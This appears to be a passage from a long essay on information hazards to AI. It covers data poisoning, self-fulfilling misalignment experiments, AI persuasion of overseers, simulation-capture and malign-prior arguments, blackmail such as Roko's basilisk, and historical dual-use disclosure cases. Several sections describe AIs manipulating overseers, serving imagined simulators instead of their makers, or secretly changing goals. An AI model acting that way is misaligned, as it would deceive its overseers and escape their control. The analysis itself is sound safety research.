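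An alien sender could easily transmit enough data. At Turchin's 100 bits a second, 250 documents of this length would take about a day and a half to send. The sender could use a later part of the signal as the trigger. But poisoned documents work by demonstrating the behaviour the attacker wants, and a sender who knows no human language can't demonstrate anything as specific as approving a payment or copying a file, though it could perhaps teach a model to produce nonsense.

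### Whether writing about hostile AI makes AI hostile

Language models also learn how AIs behave from what people write about AIs. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, used the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" in 2025 for the possibility that models become treacherous by training on stories and articles about treacherous machines. If this happens, essays on how a message could corrupt an AI might themselves be hazardous.

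Tice and colleagues tested the idea by training four models with 6.9 billion weights each. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they removed text about AI and about menacing non-human minds such as the computer HAL 9000. This filtering affected about 9% of the documents. For the third and fourth, they kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly (third) or well (fourth) in high-stakes situations. They then gave each model thousands of dilemmas with one aligned and one misaligned option. Some dilemmas resembled situations in the added documents, and others came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

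| Training data | Misaligned choices, matched dilemmas | Misaligned choices, textbook dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Writing about AI seems to matter, but adding millions of documents about bad AIs had a small effect, and only on the matched dilemmas. Filtering out text about AI had a larger effect, but the filter removed nearly all of it, so the result doesn't show that warnings about misalignment were the cause. Positive examples had by far the largest effect. Many of them described an AI that considered the misaligned action and rejected it, which suggests that a model benefits from reading about the danger if it also reads about an AI that handles it well.

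After the usual training as an assistant, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made misaligned choices in 34% of the matched dilemmas, compared with 9% for the model given good examples. The model given bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. However, some of the harm persisted when they added the bad examples only near the end of the original training. Their models were small, they trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is a limited test of what an AI would do with real power.

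These results seem hard to reconcile with the poisoning experiment, in which 250 documents were enough. A plausible reason is that no other training data showed what should follow the trigger phrase, whereas millions of other documents describe how AIs behave, and an essay about misaligned AI competes with all of them. The synthetic documents came to about 5.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and together changed results on the matched dilemmas by six percentage points. An essay of 10,000 tokens would be equal to one part in 550,000 of those tokens.

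An essay's general theme is therefore a very small hazard, but specific details could be a larger one. Tice and colleagues note that detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when somebody is watching, and they think filtering such material may still be worthwhile. These descriptions would be an information hazard in Bostrom's original sense because they would be true.

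### Human values in unfamiliar conditions

An AI's developers choose its training data, judge its answers and give it orders, so a message that changed the developers' values could affect the AI through them. Restoring the AI from a backup wouldn't help, because the developers' values would still be changed and they would give it the same orders again.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argues that people may be vulnerable in much the same way as image classifiers, which can fail badly on pictures unlike those they were trained on. Dai suspects that human values make sense only in a small range of possible situations, and that outside it our judgements become more or less arbitrary. An AI that tried to satisfy those judgements as if they were our real values could do great harm while faithfully following its instructions.

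Even without an adversary, an AI that was trying to help could corrupt its human overseers. It might give people power faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or offer them pleasures they couldn't resist. If someone asked it for the best moral arguments, it might give one that was extremely persuasive but wrong. An AI that searches for whatever people like most is, in effect, also searching for inputs that make their judgement fail.

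Dai thinks a deliberate attacker has the advantage over a defender. An attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target has adopted the new value, so an AI can learn to manipulate by trial and error. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody knows how to define the difference. People who are certain of their values can tell their AIs to block every message that might change them, but this doesn't work for people who want to keep learning, because it would block what they could learn from too.

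Several researchers replied to Dai online. One thought the analogy was weaker than it seemed, because people can reason explicitly and notice when they are in a strange situation. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in environments very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but pointed out that both can fail in the same direction, and gave cults and Nazism as examples of successful attacks by mere humans.

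Another reader asked how a person's values could be wrong at all, since there is nothing to compare them with except themselves. Dai had no complete answer. He suggested that we value things through mental models of the world, which can fail when a situation is too alien. He also suggested that values with a deep justification seem less arbitrary than ones produced by a cosmic ray hitting the brain. The definition of value corruption used here avoids part of this problem because it depends only on whether people would have rejected the change beforehand, but it doesn't help with situations so new that they had no prior view.

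The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that some inputs make people behave badly, but considered the problem less important than Dai did. Christiano had argued that an AI that accepts correction doesn't need to understand its overseers perfectly, because it would know that they want its understanding to improve, so its errors should shrink over time. Dai replied that the overseers may be mistaken about their own values too. If they prefer advisers who flatter them, an obedient AI will flatter them, and nothing in Christiano's approach will correct their mistake.

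Christiano also thought an AI could protect its user by screening messages, since recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. Suppose an attacker's AI drafts ten natural replies each time and sends the one that moves the reader furthest towards some conclusion. If the drafts' effects on the reader's opinion are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten shifts it by about 1.5 points. After 50 replies the reader has moved about 77 points, whereas honest replies would typically have moved the reader about 7 points in either direction. No single reply looks suspicious, but a screening AI as capable as the attacker's could see that the replies consistently lean one way.

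Dai objected that a good argument also pushes consistently in one direction. The screening AI can catch a lie about a fire by checking the facts, but in moral philosophy both the AI and its user may be unable to tell whether a conclusion is true. Christiano suggested that people could postpone such questions until the period of rapid technological change was over, and meanwhile tell their AIs not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. This would protect the AI's understanding of its user's values, though it works only if the user doesn't keep arguing with strangers and then change the AI's orders.

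### How well present AI persuades people

Nobody has tested whether an AI can corrupt its overseers' values, but there is good evidence about a milder kind of influence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The researchers measured the change relative to people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

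The AI systems moved opinion by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions, had chosen the issues and had done about eight hours of paid research. The AI systems also beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points and ordinary people by 8.2. After the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, they tried again and narrowed the gap to 4.1 points.

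Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. An overseer could therefore weaken an untrusted AI's influence by making it write short, slow replies, although the AI might still be as persuasive as a champion debater.

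In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the professional fundraisers by 6.6 pence. Donating is real behaviour, but the sum was small and most people already approve of the cause.

The study measured policy opinions and small donations, both of which can change without any change in a person's values. The AI's effect on opinion also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later, and its effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers talking to a stranger for about 14 minutes, while an overseer might work with the same AI every day for years. Repeated contact could make the effect build up, or it could lead the overseer to distrust the AI, and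 the study doesn't show which.

The fading of an overseer's conviction also offers little protection if the overseer can do something irreversible first. The guard in Hippke and Learned's story only has to give in once. If a briefly convinced overseer approves a new training run, it may change the AI's weights before the conviction wears off.

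## Influence from distant superintelligences that send no message

In every attack described so far, something reaches the AI or its overseers, such as a signal, a file, a training document or a persuasive reply. Some writers on AI safety have argued that a distant mind could influence an AI without any contact, because the AI might work out what that mind would do and act on its conclusion. Similarly, a shopkeeper may pay a gang that has never spoken to him because he has seen the burnt shops of people who didn't pay. The AI would have no such evidence, only its own reasoning. The arguments are entirely theoretical, and no experiment has tested them on a distant mind.

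In *Modeling distant superintelligences*, published on Arbital in 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that an AI that thinks about alien minds might run a hostile one inside itself, give in to blackmail, or change its view of who is producing everything it sees and hears.

### A hostile mind inside the AI

An AI that tries to predict a superintelligence in detail might build a model so complete that the model becomes a working mind with the same goals. The AI would then be running a hostile program on its own hardware, much as if it had received one by radio. Rougher predictions don't carry this risk. For example, anyone can predict that a chess champion will beat a beginner without reproducing the champion's thoughts.

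A commenter on the page was not worried, arguing that an AI with enough computing power to simulate such a mind would almost certainly be thinking about how it ought to think. The outcome would then depend on whether the AI judges its own robustness correctly, a problem the commenter said developers have to solve anyway. The commenter also feared that researchers would stop listening to real warnings if safety writers kept raising ones that sounded crazy.

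A reply narrowed the danger to AIs that their designers have deliberately restrained. Such an AI might have enormous computing power but use only a fraction of its abilities, while a smaller mind it was modelling would use all of its own. This worry is coherent, but designers who can restrain an AI could presumably also limit the computing power it spends on modelling any one mind.

### Counting the copies

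Suppose a distant superintelligence runs *N* copies of an AI on Earth, each with the same memories and experiences as the original. The AI on Earth cannot tell whether it is the original. If it treats all *N* + 1 possibilities as equally likely, its probability of being a copy is

*P = N / (N + 1)*

For 1,000 copies, this is 99.9%.

The result matters if the AI's goal refers to the causes of its inputs. Suppose the hospital's supply AI has the goal of carrying out the wishes of whoever is really behind its orders. In the real hospital that is the head pharmacist, but in a simulation it is the superintelligence. The AI would still have the goal its makers gave it, but it would be 99.9% sure that this goal meant serving the superintelligence. The new belief would change what the AI tries to do, as happens when a value learner trusts a forged message.

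Arbital gives three conditions for the attack. The AI must reason about what causes its experiences, and beliefs about those causes must be able to redirect its goal. It must also expect distant superintelligences to care what happens on Earth and to use a "logical" decision theory. An agent with such a theory chooses as if its decision also determined every accurate prediction of that decision. The theory matters because the superintelligence never hears from Earth and would run the copies only because it expected AIs like ours to predict that it would. It could gain control of everything the AI on Earth could ever reach, in exchange for the computation needed to run some simulations.

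The formula assumes the AI is certain that the copies exist. If the AI thinks there is only a 1% chance that any superintelligence is running them, the answer depends on how it counts the possible copies.

| Copies, if the superintelligence exists | Certain that it exists | 1% chance, worlds weighted by number of copies | 1% chance, existence considered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 9% | 0.9% |
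| 1,000 | 99.9% | 91% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 1% |

In the third column, the AI gives more weight to a possible world if it contains more minds that the AI might be. In the fourth, the AI first estimates how likely the superintelligence is to exist, and only then which mind the AI itself might be, so the probability can't exceed 1%. Philosophers disagree about which method is right. An AI that used the fourth column's method would be hard to attack by adding copies, and a superintelligence with no view of Earth wouldn't know which method the AI used.

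Christiano, who had discussed the problem before Yudkowsky wrote about it, commented on the page that giving every copy equal weight is a failure of learning. An AI that keeps predicting interference from simulators will keep being wrong, and should notice. Suppose it starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that it is a copy, and thinks simulators would visibly interfere on half of all days. Each day without interference halves the odds, so they are about even after ten days and about 1,000 to 1 against after twenty. However, these days are not evidence against being a copy if the simulators would wait for one decisive moment.

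Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines humanity asking an honest, superintelligent oracle whether the president will later be happier with a war against an alien neighbour or with giving in to its unjust demands. Humanity would easily win the war. But the oracle decides that it is probably in a simulation run by beings whose values are closer to the aliens', and that the simulators will show it a satisfied president only if it recommends surrender. It therefore predicts that the president will be happier with surrender.

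Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask how probable each case is and ignore how much depends on it. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and a copy's advice affects one planet while the original's affects a million. The original is one of 1,001 minds, but its advice affects a thousand times as many planets as all the copies' advice combined. An AI that cared about those planets would therefore act as if it were the original. This is a good answer for an AI that cares about consequences, but it doesn't help one whose goal is to please whoever is behind its orders. It also fails if the simulators can offer rewards as large as what is at stake in the real world.

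### Steering the universal prior

The earlier argument in Matolcsi's title, which Christiano published in 2016, concerns an idealised method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. The method uses the universal prior, which considers every possible computer program and gives more weight to shorter ones:

*M(x) = Σ 2^(−L(p))*

Here *x* is a string of zeros and ones, such as the data from a camera. The sum covers every program *p* whose output begins with *x*, and *L(p)* is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the program's weight. Suppose only two programs produce the data 0101. One is 10 bits long and continues with 0, and the other is 13 bits long and continues with 1. The shorter one has eight times the weight, so the next digit is 0 with probability 8/9, or about 89%.

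Christiano's worry is that a short program can contain living beings. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, restates the argument, which has five steps:

1. Some very short programs simulate entire universes. One candidate is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules.
2. If such a universe runs for long enough, intelligent beings may evolve and spread through it.
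3. They discover that their physics is simple and infer that their universe has weight in the predictions of anyone who uses the universal prior.
4. They work out which parts of their universe a short program would probably read as its output, and use those parts to write accurate predictions of what such a user will observe.
5. Accuracy preserves their program's weight. When the user faces an important decision, they change the prediction to suit themselves.

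The beings never contact the user, who brings them into existence by making the prediction. Their program could dominate the prediction even if it were only slightly shorter than the others. If the shortest honest program for the camera's data had 1,000 bits and theirs had 990, theirs would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight. The user would then rely on the beings for about 99.9% of the prediction, the same share as with the 1,000 copies.

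The roundabout program could be shorter because a program that simulates our universe directly also has to specify where in it the data come from, which might be one camera on one planet. The beings can ignore most locations, because they care only about places where somebody is making an important decision with a version of the prior that favours them. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use such a version, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. Together, these guesses would save the beings' program 30 to 40 bits. Xu also guesses that 16 bytes (128 bits) might be enough to specify the Game of Life, a suitable starting pattern and a place to read the output, though the true figure could be up to 1,000 bytes.

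Even on the low estimate, the beings' program would need to save about 90 more bits, which it could do when specifying the location. Picking out one cubic metre of the observable universe takes almost 270 bits, and Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, notes that the beings would not bother to predict data from inside a star or a dust cloud. But a direct program could save the same bits by searching our universe for the sensors of intelligent decision-makers, if it could define "intelligent" briefly. The comparison then depends on whether that definition takes more bits than specifying a universe in which intelligence evolves and chooses its own targets, and nobody has calculated either number.

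The numbers also depend on the programming language. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, names this as one of two well-known problems with the method. The other is that no computer can calculate the prior. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof that no computable method can eventually learn every computable pattern. Given any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by always choosing a next digit to which the predictor gave a probability of 50% or less. The sequence is therefore computable, but the predictor never learns it.

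A real AI could therefore use only an approximation, and a practical approximation would probably avoid slow programs. Schmidhuber (2002) proposed a "speed prior" because the original prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. In Xu's description, the speed prior adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. If a simulated universe needed 2²⁰⁰ steps to produce a civilisation capable of the attack, the speed prior would penalise its program by 200 bits. This should remove many hostile programs, though it might not remove those that simulate a universe whose inhabitants evolve quickly.

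Rival civilisations might also cancel one another out, because they would want different things. Xu replies that each could interfere only occasionally. If 100 equally influential civilisations each interfered with 1% probability, each could expect about a hundredth of the resources at stake, which might still be worthwhile if the resources were vast. The civilisations also have no way to see which parts of their universe a program reads. They could write to many likely places at once, but they would never learn whether it had worked.

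Solomonoff's method does limit the total damage. Sterkenburg shows that its total excess error relative to any program in the mixture is at most the logarithm of one over that program's weight. For an honest program of 1,000 bits, the limit is 1,000 bits for all time. A prediction that gives a probability of 0.1% to what actually happens uses up about 10 bits, so the beings could cause about 100 such mistakes. That is a small number for an endless future, but one mistake might be enough if it determined who controlled an AI.

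Wyeth used to think the whole argument was wrong, since a good predictor should give the simulators only as much weight as they deserve. He changed his mind in part because Solomonoff's method treats the predictor as standing outside the world it predicts. The predictor therefore has no reason to expect its data to come from a sensor that some agent is using, and the simulators' program can exploit this. He still guesses that the prior is not hostile in practice, because the argument requires so much of the simulators and because their program loses weight whenever an important moment passes without interference. Wei Dai suggested that the simulators could avoid this loss by stopping old simulations and restarting them from the present, so that there would always be as many copies as before.

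Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, argues in a review below Xu's article that the danger doesn't depend on Solomonoff's method. In her story, a mind wakes up in a chalk circle, surrounded by wizards who summoned it to save their world. It strongly wants to help whoever summoned it. After long study, it concludes that it is probably in a simulation and that the simulators are its real summoners, so it serves them instead of the wizards. Kosoy thinks this could happen to any powerful AI that prefers simple explanations and looks for a theory of its own observations rather than a theory of the world.

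A commenter replied that a human in the same position would keep helping the wizard in front of him, because concrete attachments usually outweigh abstract arguments. Kosoy answered that people also do strange things for gods they believe will reward or punish them. These observations are true of humans but aren't good evidence about an AI with an unfamiliar design. Xu accepts that the argument might not matter in the real world because the prior is so hard to compute, and Matolcsi says that probably none of it will matter there for some time.

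### Value capture

*Value Capture* (2024), a short forum post, describes an attack on an AI whose makers have given it a correct goal. They have written the goal as a function that scores outcomes, and attached it to a superintelligent program that searches for the output with the highest score. A distant superintelligence simulates more copies of this program than will ever run on Earth, and attaches them to a function of its own. It also alters the simulations so that the copies believe they have Earth's function.

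The search program on Earth can infer that all this may have happened, but it cannot tell whether it is one of the copies. To maximise its actual function, whatever that is, it should act as if that function is the distant superintelligence's. The original reasons exactly as the copies do, so it serves the distant superintelligence too.

One critic asked why the program should care about this particular superintelligence when it can imagine 10^(10³⁰) others with different goals. The post's author replied that the simulators might not be so varied. If civilisations tend to fail at AI safety in similar ways, they might produce large groups of superintelligences with similar values. The simulators could also agree, without communicating, to give their copies the goal of working out the full range of simulators' values and serving a mixture of them. That is possible, but nobody has data on how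 other civilisations fail.

The critic also objected that a program with a hard-coded goal has no reason to serve anyone else. If a program scores outcomes with the function in its memory, an output that serves a distant superintelligence gets a low score, whatever the program believes about its copies. This is correct for programs that work that way, as the author acknowledged in the post. The attack only works on a program that treats its goal as an unknown fact and tries to work out which function it is "really" supposed to maximise. The author did not know how common such designs would be, and hoped that anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the system would avoid them.

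### Blackmail and Roko's basilisk

In Arbital's example of blackmail, an AI considers what a distant mind that wants only paperclips would do. It concludes that this mind will do something terrible unless the AI immediately adopts the goal of filling the universe with paperclips and hides the change from its programmers. Complying would fully corrupt the AI's values.

The blackmailer gains only if its victims give in. Let *q* be the chance that a victim does, *G* what the blackmailer then gains, and *C* the cost of punishing a victim who refuses. A sincere threat is worthwhile if

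*qG > (1 − q)C*

An AI that never gives in has a *q* of 0, so a blackmailer can only lose resources by threatening it. But refusal has to be almost perfectly reliable. If the prize is worth 1,000 times the resources used to carry out the punishment, the blackmailer gains on average as long as more than one victim in 1,001 gives in. The defence also assumes that the blackmailer can predict the AI's policy. A blackmailer that couldn't might make the threat anyway, but then it would be hard for the AI to know in advance what the threat was.

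The best-known argument of this kind, Roko's basilisk, concerns threats to humans. In 2010 Roko, a user of the discussion site LessWrong, suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't helped to build it, perhaps by torturing simulated copies of them. The threat was supposed to make people build it sooner. Anyone who had never heard the idea would be safe, since a threat can't motivate someone who doesn't know about it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic from the site for several years, which made it famous. He later said he had been shocked that someone would publish an idea they believed could get its readers tortured.

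Most decision theorists who have discussed the argument reject it. Once the superintelligence exists, nothing it does can make its creation earlier, so torturing people would waste resources. A defender could answer that it would want to be the kind of agent that keeps its threats. But that disposition could have influenced people in the past only if they could tell an AI that would punish them from one that wouldn't, and humans can't predict a superintelligence in such detail. People can also refuse to respond to threats. And for any imagined AI that punishes people for not helping to create it, one can imagine another that punishes them for helping. If these objections are right, spreading the idea does harm mainly by distressing readers who believe it.

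### An AI that does not think about aliens

As a defence, Arbital proposes designing the first advanced AI so that it doesn't think about aliens at all. Arbital makes an exception for an AI that acts with full autonomy, but says that no known task would require a more limited AI to consider distant superintelligences. An AI that designs batteries, for instance, could presumably do its job without thinking about them.

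The page acknowledges that this would mean suppressing a question a capable AI would naturally ask, for example when considering why astronomers have found no other civilisations. Christiano called the attempt futile, because if humans can imagine such scenarios, a sophisticated AI will too. Language models can learn the idea even more directly, since developers train them on web text and these arguments have been online for years.

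This defence, which keeps an AI from thinking about aliens, is least suitable for a system that decodes signals from space, though such a system would need it most. The system has to consider who sent a signal and why. If it could not think about aliens, it might mistake a real message for noise, and it would be unable to suspect the sender of lying.

Arbital also suggests safeguards that sound an alarm when the AI begins to imagine distant minds trying to manipulate it. The alarm would have to recognise this line of thought even though an advanced AI might not express it in words. The page advises caution about designs in which the AI's beliefs alone could cause a catastrophe, with no check from a signal that its makers control. A shutdown switch could provide that check. If the supply AI stops whenever the switch is on, the staff can stop it even if it is convinced that they don't exist.

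Another option is to let the AI think about simulators but have it always act as if it were the original. If every copy followed this rule, the simulators would gain nothing by running copies. In the comments on Wyeth's article, one participant proposed a similar policy of refusing to do what hostile simulators want. Another objected that an agent cannot choose to ignore its own beliefs, because it needs them to predict what its actions will do. The rule works if the AI is unsure only about which copy it is. It offers much less protection if hostile programs have already distorted the AI's ordinary predictions, because the AI then has no reliable picture of the real world to act on.

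### Using the same argument on a hostile AI

The idea of influencing an AI through simulations began as a plan to protect humans. Arbital credits it to Rolf Nelson, who proposed it in 2007 as a way for a friendly AI to influence an unfriendly one, and Bostrom later discussed it as "anthropic capture". Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) develops it into a detailed offer. If humanity builds a safe superintelligence and settles a large part of the universe, it should simulate many young AIs that have just seized power from their makers. Any AI that leaves the humans on Earth unharmed, and permanently commits to doing so, would receive ten real planets.

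An AI that had really seized power would not know whether it was in one of these simulations. If it assigns probability *p* to being in one, then by sparing Earth it loses one planet with probability 1 − *p* and gains ten with probability *p*. It should accept the offer if 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is true when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. It would have to commit before it became clever enough to tell a simulation from reality.

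Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that successful versions of humanity could offer enough to save the others. If preventing our failure would have taken 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, the successful versions would be so rare that they would have to offer about 4 × 10²² planets to save one. Matolcsi thinks our chances are far better than that, especially if one counts the different ways history could have gone over the past 200 years.

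Soares also opposes threatening simulated AIs with torture, and Matolcsi agrees, mainly on moral grounds. Matolcsi doesn't regard the offer of ten planets as a threat, because an AI that refuses could still live on a server. For most goals, it would be better off than if nobody had simulated it. An AI with a policy of refusing blackmail could therefore accept the offer.

Matolcsi says he published the plan mainly so that a future AI could read it and take it as evidence that humans would keep the promise. The plan therefore does include a message to the AI, though an honest one about what he hopes to do. It would fail with an AI that couldn't think about simulators or always acted as if it were the original rather than a simulated copy. These safeguards against hostile simulators would therefore also prevent friendly ones from restraining an AI that turned against its makers.

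## Information hazards in biology, nuclear physics, computer security and public health

Biologists, physicists, security researchers and journalists have had to decide whether to publish information that could hurt people. Unlike the writers on alien messages, they can look back at what happened after those decisions. Garrett suggests that SETI researchers could learn from the rules for dual-use research, meaning research that people could use for good or harm.

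### What kind of hazard a hostile message is

Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by what somebody passes on. A data hazard comes from specific material, such as a blueprint for a hydrogen bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be enough for a capable reader even without details. For example, showing that a nuclear bomb works encourages others to try to build one. An attention hazard comes from pointing out a fact that is already public. Attackers must search among countless ways to do harm, so a published list of our worst weaknesses saves them work.

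A hostile program received from space could be both a data hazard and an attention hazard. The recording is a data hazard because anyone who has it can run the program. If observatories have already released the raw data, announcing that the data contain a program creates an attention hazard. Trying to suppress the discovery could make this worse. Bostrom notes that clumsy suppression often backfires because an adversary may infer that a hidden idea is valuable.

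Other entries in the catalogue concern harm to the reader. A "neuropsychological hazard" arises from the way human brains work and would not affect a more ideal mind. The Go program KataGo has a similar weakness, since it fails to recognize rings of stones. A "commitment hazard" can arise when knowing something weakens a person's bargaining position, such as when they learn of a blackmailer's threat.

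The "ideological hazard" is the entry in Bostrom's typology closest to prompt injection. In his example, Bob is committed to doing whatever a certain scripture says, but doesn't know that it tells him to drink sea water. If someone truthfully tells him, he will harm himself. An AI that obeys every instruction in its input is vulnerable in the same way. Commands themselves fall outside Bostrom's definition, but the fact that a document contains one is dangerous to a reader who obeys documents. The example also suggests making Bob less obedient as an alternative to censorship.

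### Bird flu and mirror life

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. That December a biosecurity board that advises the US government recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work.

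The board wanted the missing details to go privately to researchers with a good reason to see them, but nobody set up a workable system for choosing those researchers. Leaving out the details would have done nothing about the idea hazard, because Fouchier had already described his result at a conference that September. Supporters of publication argued that laboratories monitoring wild flu needed to know which mutations to look for. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers and new information, the board changed its advice. It supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and both appeared by the end of June. Flu researchers had agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

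The argument over the papers began after the teams had made the viruses, when publication was the main thing left to control. U.S. policy now tries to intervene earlier. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which gives a virus or other biological agent more harmful properties. The policy can apply to any biological agent, whereas earlier rules relied mainly on lists of agents (Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, 2026). An independent body reviews doubtful projects, and researchers who break the rules can lose access to federal life-science funding for up to five years. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy and says it prohibits experiments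 like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

A footnote extends the ban to mirror organisms, which would be microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that life uses. Nobody has made one. Immune systems recognise many molecules by their shape, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of the danger in *Science* and released a long technical report with the article. They accepted an attention hazard for the chance to stop the work before anyone could make such an organism. That seems reasonable, because making one would take years of difficult laboratory work, which a warning does little to shorten.

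Scientists disagree about both the mirror-life ban and the wider policy. A report on the Chinese news site Huxiu, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight. He says the policy could turn out too lax or too strict in practice. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall believes it is meant to frighten researchers away from all work on infectious disease. Of 40 projects the government paused in 2025 over possible gain-of-function work, about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

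According to Wain-Hobson, the policy generally does not restrict purely computational research unless it leads to a dangerous organism or involves certain foreign parties. Scientists may therefore study a hazardous design on a computer, but may not use federal money to build it. This rule would be sensible for an alien virus blueprint like the one in *Pluribus*, but not for an alien AI, because running the program on a computer is the dangerous step.

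### Nuclear secrets that nobody has to classify

Physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before any government asked them to. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes how Leo Szilard and others in the United States withheld several papers on nuclear fission from publication in 1940, for fear of helping Nazi Germany. One paper reported that graphite would work very well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Publishing the American paper might have corrected their mistake.

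After the war, Congress went much further with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called Restricted Data. In the 1954 version of the act, the category covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, except data the government has released. Such information is "born secret", meaning the law covers it as soon as it exists, without any official having to classify it. Quist notes that it doesn't have to belong to the government. In a brief quoted by the New York Law Journal, the government explained that this automatic secrecy gives officials time to assess new information before anybody reveals it. If astronomers decoded a workable bomb design from a signal, American law would presumably treat it as Restricted Data, although the SETI declaration asks them to publish what they find.

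The government tested the law in court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had written an article for the magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. He said all his information came from public sources. The magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the article's technical accuracy, and the department received a copy on 27 February. It replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

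In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the judge accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement by following the article, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work. He noted that in the late 1930s French physicists had left an essential part of the chain reaction out of their equation, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. The physicist Hans Bethe had also sworn that the ideas in the article were not in the public literature.

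Warren based his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, an error a later court could correct, but wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war, which no court could reverse. On 26 March he decided to bar the magazine from printing the technical parts unless both sides agreed to mediation, and the order followed.

Taken alone, this reasoning would allow a court to suppress almost anything with a conceivable link to catastrophe. Warren also required the government to show grave, direct and immediate harm, but the harm he described was that some country "could" build a bomb sooner, which is several steps short of a war. A judge who applied the same reasoning to an alien program would very likely ban its publication because the possible harm includes human extinction, even though no witness could know the subject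 as well as Bethe knew hydrogen bombs.

The ban on Morland's article lasted six months. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the H-bomb secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, then described the secret in a letter to another senator, which a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published. The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported that the government dropped its case the next day. Morland's article appeared in November, after the dispute had cost the magazine $150,000.

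The lawsuit probably revealed more than Morland could have revealed alone. Warren found that public sources suggested several possible designs, but none correctly described the type the United States used. By suing, the government told everybody that Morland was on the right track. It also had to give the court secret documents, and the press report *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* quotes government lawyers as saying that some were more sensitive than Morland's article. Secrecy & Government Bulletin's *Twenty Years After* (1999) describes the article as broad and conceptual, with some errors. No public evidence connects any country's bomb to the article, although such a connection would be hard to detect.

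Secrecy worked in 1940 because only a few scientists had the results, most of them agreed on the danger, and they needed to stay silent for only a few years. In 1979 many outsiders could piece the secret together from material in libraries. A strong signal from space would be even harder to keep secret.

### Software flaws and the 90-day deadline

Publishing a flaw in widely used software too early can help criminals, but keeping it secret forever also helps them. Most security researchers favour coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a repair. Many set a deadline and publish the details when it expires, whether or not the maker has acted. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, has used a standard deadline of 90 days since 2014.

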